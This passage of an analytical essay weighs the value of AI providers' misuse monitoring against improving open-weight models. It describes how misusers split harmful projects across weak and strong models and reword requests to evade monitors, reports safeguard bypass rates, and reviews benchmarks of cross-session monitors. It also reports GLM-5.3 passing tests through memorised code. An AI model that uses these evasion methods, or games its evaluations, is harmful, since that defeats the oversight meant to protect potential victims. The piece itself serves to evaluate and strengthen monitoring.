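With a 50% chance of detection, the formula gives about 18 points for the first row and 2 for the graduate science questions. These figures measure test performance rather than harm avoided, and they overstate the advantage most misusers could get. The 57.2% score came from Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use. GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, scored 40.7%, and CAISI had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. The near-equal scores in mathematics also mean little,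 because both models got almost everything right and the test can't show which is better at harder problems.

### Cyber tests of newer Chinese models

Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, estimates how far it lags behind the frontier. The US government estimates the lag at about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautions that the open models might not match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

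On one task, the gap between open-weight and provider-monitored models has nearly closed. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 developed working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 14% for Mythos. If monitoring had a 50% chance of detecting attackers who used Mythos, and those it detected switched to GLM-5.3, it would lower the success rate by only one percentage point. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and has since replaced with stronger models.

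The gap is wider on longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen simulated attacks with many dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that when Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in public code, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code, so a high score on these simpler tests may be weak evidence of how well any of the models would handle unfamiliar software.

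*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found that Kimi K3 performed worse than the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. In another test with 41 software flaws, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which was the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

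An attacker who needs only the early steps may therefore lose little by switching to an open model, while one who needs the whole attack to succeed may lose a lot. The simulated network had no defenders, so all these models would probably do worse against a well-guarded company.

Safeguards do little to limit how people can misuse open models. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for one of Z.ai's competitors, but GLM-5.2 also never refused to develop an attack in CAISI's tests. Anyone who has a model's parameters can also often undo its training to refuse.

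### Biology

Evidence about biology is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions, and in more detail, than US models did. But the test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it measured willingness to help, not ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the research group SaferAI places GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks.

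If that is right, a beginner can now get advice outside any US provider's monitoring that is probably about as good as the advice in the eight-week laboratory trial. That trial found no clear benefit from the models of mid-2025. Monitoring hosted models therefore matters mainly for what the newest models add, such as the faster planning in Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2. Nobody can confidently estimate the "best unmonitored model" term for biological weapons without a similar exercise using an open model.

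### A weak model that plans and a strong model that solves

A misuser can combine several models, an idea Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt introduced in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). A weak model with few safeguards divides a harmful project into parts and does the easy ones. The misuser then gives the hard parts that look harmless to a stronger model, which would refuse the project as a whole. In Brown and colleagues' experiment, the weak model solved none of the exercises alone, but the two models together solved 36.7% to 40%.

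When a misuser plans a project with a weaker open-weight model, the provider of the strong model can't see the planning. But the misuser still has to send that provider the parts the weaker model can't do, and a cross-session monitor can link the traces those requests leave.

As open models improve, misusers need less help from the stronger hosted model. Suppose a project has 20 hard parts, and each gives the provider an independent 5% chance of detecting the project. The overall chance of detection is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If a better open model can do 15 of those parts, only five reach the provider, and the chance falls to 23%. Suppose the better open model also halves the advantage of using the hosted model, from 4 points to 2. The marginal value of monitoring, which is the chance of detection times that advantage, then falls from about 2.6 points to 0.5, a drop of more than four-fifths.

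Attackers already mix models, though their reasons are unclear. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an espionage group, Vapor Panda, that used agents running mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a commercial model that investigators couldn't identify. The group may have saved its hardest problems for the commercial model or used it as a backup. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, documentation for the group's software suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

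### Logs kept by companies that host open models

Providers can still see some use of open-weight models. Many people use DeepSeek through the company's own service, which stored chat histories in an unprotected database that Wiz found in 2025. But investigators in another country may be unable to obtain such records.

Cloud companies also sell access to open models that they run themselves. These hosts process prompts in readable form, so they could store them and check them for misuse, as OpenAI does. Little public evidence shows how many hosts do this or how long they keep the records.

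A customer can instead rent computers and install the model on them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, on its own cloud servers. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running the model locally must handle logging and monitoring themselves. A misuser won't do this. The cloud company would still know who paid, how many chips they rented and which addresses their machines contacted. If a victim reported an attack from one of those machines, these records could lead to the customer even without a record of the prompts.

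The size of the best open models makes renting more likely. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Processing a request takes additional memory. Smaller models run on a home computer, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they could take up to a year to match the frontier. An amateur who wants complete privacy may therefore face a lag much longer than four months.

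Better checks by hosts would also make closed providers' monitoring more useful. In the example, suppose every misuser who switches to an open model has to use a host, and hosts stop 30% of them. The success rate with the open model falls from 6% to 4.2%, so monitoring the closed model lowers the overall success rate by 2.9 percentage points instead of 2.

### The case against long monitoring

Open-weight models eventually catch up with hosted models on any fixed task. If the lag is four to seven months, someone who starts a nine-month project with the best hosted model could finish it with an open model as good as the one they started with. A patient person could wait and never use the hosted model. Keeping records for a long time is meant to help detect slow projects, and the people running those projects lose least by waiting. But anyone who used the hosted model in the early months would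 have left records that might still matter to an investigator.

Skilled attackers can also stop using monitored providers immediately, and some have. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and investigators confirmed that it had been active inside nine of them. Help Net Security reports that in a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers ran the model on their own server. If nobody else hosted it, no provider had prompts to examine.

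NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, according to the Taiwanese company TeamT5, state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine work to AI. They favour DeepSeek because it has weak safeguards and costs little to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the most capable misusers leave monitored services for these reasons, monitoring will mostly catch careless, less dangerous people.

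Ordinary users lose the same amount of privacy however little misuse monitoring prevents. When the unmonitored alternative improves from 0% to 9% in the example, each stored conversation prevents a tenth as much misuse as before.

### Why misusers still use hosted models

Attackers have had capable open models for years, but providers still catch them misusing hosted ones. TeamT5's chief analyst told reporters that Western models are "highly sought-after" among Chinese hackers, although the models' safeguards take more effort to bypass. One group used Anthropic's coding agent to move through a Taiwanese technology company's network. A small firm that sells hacking software used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

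These cases show that attackers still use monitored models, but the cases are poor evidence that monitoring works. Researchers learned of the ChatGPT case from screenshots on a public shared drive, and NDTV doesn't mention whether OpenAI had already noticed it. Even a successful ban may prevent little. The studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles needed friendly conversation, which an open model could have supplied the same day.

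Detecting misuse can be useful even when banning the account isn't. A provider that finds a list of targets can warn the organisations on it and pass account details to other providers. This benefit doesn't depend on the capability gap between the provider's models and open-weight ones. Investigators sometimes get similar information about misuse of open models, as when they recovered transcripts of Vapor Panda's instructions to its agents, but by then the group had already reached its victims.

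Open models can't fully replace Claude for laboratories that copy its outputs, because those laboratories want Claude's answers in particular. Stopping the copying may also slow the improvement of open models. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of copying, and all four have released open models. If the copied answers made those models better at tasks useful to misusers, catching the copying earlier would have limited what all other misusers could do without being monitored. Outsiders can't tell how much the copying contributed, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping it.

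Delay is valuable if defenders use the time. AISI describes the gap before similar abilities become available without safeguards as time for defenders to prepare. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 software flaws, and flaws repaired during those months stay repaired. But defenders can have very little time. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes became public but before users received them. In biology, a few months' delay helps less because new vaccines and better checks on DNA orders usually take longer.

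### Which monitoring to keep as the gap moves

The gap between closed and open models may stop narrowing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models, and that Alibaba did not release the parameters of its latest flagship model when introducing it. China's commerce ministry has also proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If closed models continued to improve and open ones did not, success in the example might rise to 14% with the monitored model and stay at 6% with the alternative. Monitoring would then lower the success rate by 4 percentage points instead of 2.

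These measures can't take back models that people have already downloaded, so GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro will remain available to people who want to misuse them even if their developers never release another open model.

Open models are already good enough for fraud, propaganda and simple hacking that monitoring does little to prevent them beyond making people go to the trouble of switching models. In these cases, monitoring is mainly useful for identifying victims and connecting accounts, which usually requires keeping data for only a short time. Monitoring does more to prevent long cyberattacks, because closed models are much better at completing them, though this benefit could shrink within months.

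Biological weapons are harder to judge because the gap between open and closed models is poorly known and the harm could be enormous. If monitoring reduced the chance that an attempt to kill 100,000 people would succeed by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save an average of 100 lives per attempt. That could justify keeping records longer for a narrow set of biological requests, even if open models were close behind. Once an open model gave misusers the same help, keeping those records longer would be justified only if it also led to arrests or deterred people from trying.

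A provider should therefore repeat the comparison whenever a strong open model appears, using the specific task that its longer records are meant to guard against. Anthropic's list of models that require 30 days of records still includes Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds for that model, open models will match its cyber ability between October 2026 and January 2027. After that, Anthropic would need another reason to keep Fable 5 records for cyber risks, such as tracing stolen credentials or warning victims.

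## Testing whether the monitoring works

A provider's claim that its monitor catches 95% of misuse can be true even if the monitor misses nearly every slow campaign. Suppose a test contains one bulk-copying campaign of 9,500 requests and 99 slow campaigns of five requests each. A monitor that flags every copying request and nothing else catches 95% of the harmful requests but only 1% of the campaigns.

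### What to measure

The share of whole campaigns caught is a better starting point, as long as the tester defines a campaign sensibly. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) groups activity into six-day sequences and counts a sequence as malicious if it includes at least one anomalous day. A two-month campaign would become about 20 overlapping sequences, and a detector could flag most of them without linking them to each other.

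A monitor can also catch a campaign too late to prevent much harm. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of campaigns, but one catches them when the misuser has 20% of what the project needs and the other when the misuser has 90%. If missed campaigns count as complete, misusers end up with an average of 36% of what they need under the faster monitor and 92% under the slower one. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests whether a monitor detects an attack before the step that achieves its goal. But it marks that step for only six of its 26 attack types, and for the other 20, detection at any point counts as success.

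Testers should count false positives per harmless user, over the whole period the monitor covers. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of sessions and its mistakes are independent, someone with 200 sessions in a year has an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag that year. If the mistakes fall mostly on the same people, such as toxicologists, the monitor wrongly flags fewer users but flags each of them many times.

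The calendar time needed to detect misuse depends partly on how often the monitor runs. In a test on security logs, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared releasing alerts immediately with releasing them hourly. Hourly release didn't change the share of attacks caught or the false positives, but it raised the median time to detection from 3 seconds to 39 minutes. With slow misuse, a delay can last weeks. Testers should record when the first harmful request arrived, when the records first held enough evidence, and when somebody acted.

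### Why one study reports 93% and another reports frequent misses

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures both how much a misuser gains by splitting up a task and how hard the splitting is to detect. The researchers had a model rewrite existing test questions to be more harmful and more difficult. They kept only questions that several strong models answered the same way, a safety-trained Claude model refused, and weaker open models usually got wrong. About 1% met all three conditions, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller set on cybersecurity.

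When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 answered 1.3% correctly because it refused most of them. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking parts for GPT-5 and combined the replies, the success rate rose to 50.6%. But the weak model could have scored about 25% by guessing among four choices, so the uplift was closer to 26 percentage points than 49. The uplift also depended on which open model the misuser had. Qwen3-235B, a larger one, answered 73% correctly both with and without GPT-5's help.

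To test detection, the researchers treated parts of the refused questions as harmful and parts of questions that models answer freely as harmless. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single parts and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

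Using a user's history improved detection. One detector selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, for a larger Llama model to read together, which raised that model's score from 0.71 to 0.86. But when the researchers set a detector of this kind to catch 90% of the harmful cases, only 13–19% of its flags were correct. A table in the paper labels the other 81–87% the false positive rate, but this is the share of flags that were wrong, which can differ greatly from the share of harmless users flagged. Brown and colleagues conclude that split tasks can still often escape such detectors.

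*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, calls guarding against split tasks "surprisingly easy". It uses 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. A small model that judged all the parts so far each time a new one arrived stopped 93% of attacks, and it remained effective when the researchers mixed in many random tasks. The 93% figure should be read alongside a false positive rate, since a monitor that blocked everything would stop every attack.

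The sequential monitor receives all the parts in order in one context, so it doesn't have to link them. The 2025 benchmark also assumes that the provider knows which requests come from the same user. But its detector has to find a few telling parts in a long history and distinguish them from harmless requests on similar subjects.

A provider can't expect to catch 93% of campaigns unless it can also link the parts of each one. If its linking system assembled all the parts of only 40% of campaigns, and the monitor caught 93% of those and no others, the provider would catch about 37% overall.

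### Recreated campaigns and split office tasks

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreates 24 reported cyber campaigns as series of requests in separate sessions. Thirteen of the original campaigns had direct evidence that the attackers used a language model. The researchers made 100 variations of each campaign and reworded the parts until a single-session judge allowed them. That judge's near-chance performance on the finished dataset is therefore no evidence of how well single-session monitors would do against ordinary attackers.

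Seven detectors then examined actions together with related ones, such as those that used the same file or web address. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful actions found. A perfect score is 1, and the detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.96 across all the campaigns.

For single campaigns, the best detector scored between 0.06 and 0.81. Each score is based on one campaign's actions and the harmless actions from the whole test, so small campaigns score low. In the worst case, the detector classified 94.7% of actions correctly, but only about one in 30 of its flags was correct. Neither set of scores measures how many of the 24 campaigns an analyst would have recognised.

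The researchers split individual samples, rather than whole campaigns, between training and testing, so the detectors were probably tested on new variations of campaigns they had been trained on. A provider worried about a new kind of misuse would need a test that leaves whole campaigns out of the training data.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks involving databases, messages and other workplace systems. Six of the seven agents tested refused 88–96% of the tasks when given them whole. When given each task in parts, with the conversation cleared between parts, the same six agents refused at least one part of only 6–17% of the tasks and fully completed 43–68%.

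DecompBench tests refusals and has no cross-session monitor. Its nearest equivalent to a detection result comes from three safety classifiers, which judged each part of a task alone and labelled about 97% of the parts harmless. An average task has six parts, so if the judgements were independent, the classifiers would flag at least one part in about 17% of tasks. That rate is low partly because DecompBench used the classifiers to confirm that the parts looked harmless. A provider that has measured only its model's refusal rate has not tested whether its monitoring detects slow misuse.

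### The missing experiment

Replaying confirmed cases could help a provider choose a retention period, and would be more useful if the test also varied account linking. The tester would replay the cases using 1, 7, 30, 90 and 365 days of records, each with and without linking, and plot the share of campaigns caught at a fixed false positive rate.

The table shows what a perfect monitor could achieve in a simple case. Each campaign contains two telling requests, made at random times, and the monitor needs both to detect the campaign. The misuser sends each request from one of four accounts, chosen at random.

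| Days of records | 14-day campaign, accounts linked | 14-day campaign, not linked | 270-day campaign, accounts linked | 270-day campaign, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 3% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 75% | 19% | 5% | 1% |
| 30 | 100% | 25% | 21% | 5% |
| 90 | 100% | 25% | 56% | 14% |
| 365 | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

For the long campaign, a month of linked records does almost as well as a year of unlinked ones. If real results looked like this, a provider with poor linking should improve it before asking to store everyone's conversations for longer. If they looked like the 14-day columns, detection would not justify keeping records beyond 30 days.

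A third run could use the provider's actual system for linking accounts, including its mistakes. Comparing this run with one in which the tester supplies the correct links would show how many campaigns the provider misses because it fails to connect accounts.

No published study appears to have run the whole experiment, but several have run parts of it. Isak and Dressman compared monitoring with and without linking a user's sessions, but did not vary the number of days.

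Azarafrooz, of the company Intrinsec AI, showed the same model 26 attacks in three ways: one session at a time, the whole history at once, or 50 messages selected from that history. In a harder version of the test, another model had reworded many of the sessions that looked harmful on their own. The 28 harmless cases included 14 made to resemble attacks.

| What the model saw | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary cases | False alarms, look-alikes |
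|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The model caught no more of the reworded attacks when it saw the whole history than when it saw one session at a time, although it raised fewer false alarms with the whole history. The history fitted easily into the model's context, so the model missed attacks that were in its context. Selecting messages for the model to read worked better, but the test was small and used one family of models.

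Other monitoring research suggests that more history can make detection worse. *StepShield* (2026), which tests how early monitors notice an agent misbehaving, gave an AI judge different amounts of the agent's earlier activity. The judge caught 58% of cases from the current step alone, 62% with five preceding steps and 60% with all preceding steps. *HSMLog* (2026) found that detection in security hardware logs declined similarly once the window passed a certain size, because unrelated events diluted the evidence. So in the replay, the line for a monitor that reads everything might fall after 30 or 90 days.

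The closest test of different window lengths comes from research on password-stealing malware. *Tracking What Works* (2026) found that a 14-day window reconstructed campaigns more completely than larger windows did, but found fewer of them, missing some small and medium-sized ones. The data covered 47 days and the longest campaign appeared to last 44, so some had probably started earlier or continued afterwards. For the same reason, a replay meant to judge 365 days of records would need well over a year of data.

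Testers should also check that the monitor has the records its window is supposed to cover. *Bounded Retained History in a Proxy Flow Replay* (2026) studied a network monitor with room for only 256 records. Under such a limit, the retained records can differ substantially from the full history of the nominal period. An AI provider may also advertise a 90-day window but keep only each user's top 20 messages from it.

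### Why test scores can overstate real performance

Many tests contain far more misuse than real traffic does. Isak and Dressman tested their single-session monitor on a balanced set of attacks and harmless cases, and 96.2% of its flags were correct. If the monitor made mistakes at the same rate in traffic where one case in 10,000 was an attack, only about one flag in 400 would be correct.

Attackers in tests often don't respond to the monitor. Isak and Dressman assumed one account per attacker, but they tested what happens when someone floods the history with copies of suspicious messages. Recall, the share of attacks caught, fell from 59% to 43% for the monitor that kept the 20 most suspicious messages, but stayed between 62% and 73% for the monitor that listed components. Brown and colleagues went further in their 2026 study and gave six people two months to defeat their monitor.

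Tests usually compress time too. That study counts an attacker's turns, and Azarafrooz measures how far into the sequence of messages the first detection comes, regardless of their dates. A tester could give recorded requests new dates spread over a year to check whether the monitor still had the right records. But this would miss changes that happen during a real year, such as a new classifier that scores the same request differently or a misuser who switches to another model.

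Synthetic harmless traffic can make detection too easy. In FragBench, the malicious records came from agents that ran tools in a sealed environment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made up the harmless records, including the tool results, without running any tools. In an early version, the two kinds were almost trivial to tell apart because the harmless sessions were unrelated to one another. Mehta and colleagues then matched the harmless and malicious series on length and several other features, but acknowledge that differences they didn't measure may remain. A detector could still score well by recognising invented tool results. Testing it on records of real harmless tasks, run in the same environment, would show whether it relies on this.

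Using real conversations doesn't fully solve this problem. Isak and Dressman drew harmless cases from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but their attacks came from agents following a script. A harder test would include harmless users whose goals resemble an attacker's, such as security staff building a mock phishing page for training.

### A checklist for an outside assessor

1. Ask how many whole campaigns the test included. Catching nine out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.
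2. For each campaign, get the number of days before detection and the share of the project the misuser had completed by then. Count missed campaigns as complete.
3. Ask what share of harmless users the monitor flagged, with a separate figure for specialists whose work resembles misuse. No false alarms in 14 cases could still mean a true rate of 19%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the provider would need about 30,000 harmless users without a single flag.
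4. Find out whether the provider's own system linked the accounts or the test supplied the links.
5. Request results for several lengths of records at the same false positive rate, including the length the provider actually uses.
6. Check that the test includes kinds of campaigns that the monitor never saw in training.
7. Have people who know the monitor's rules try to evade it over weeks or months. For long-running agents, compare behaviour with the version the owner approved.
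8. Run a few harmless imitation campaigns on the live service without warning the reviewers, and record when somebody acts on them.
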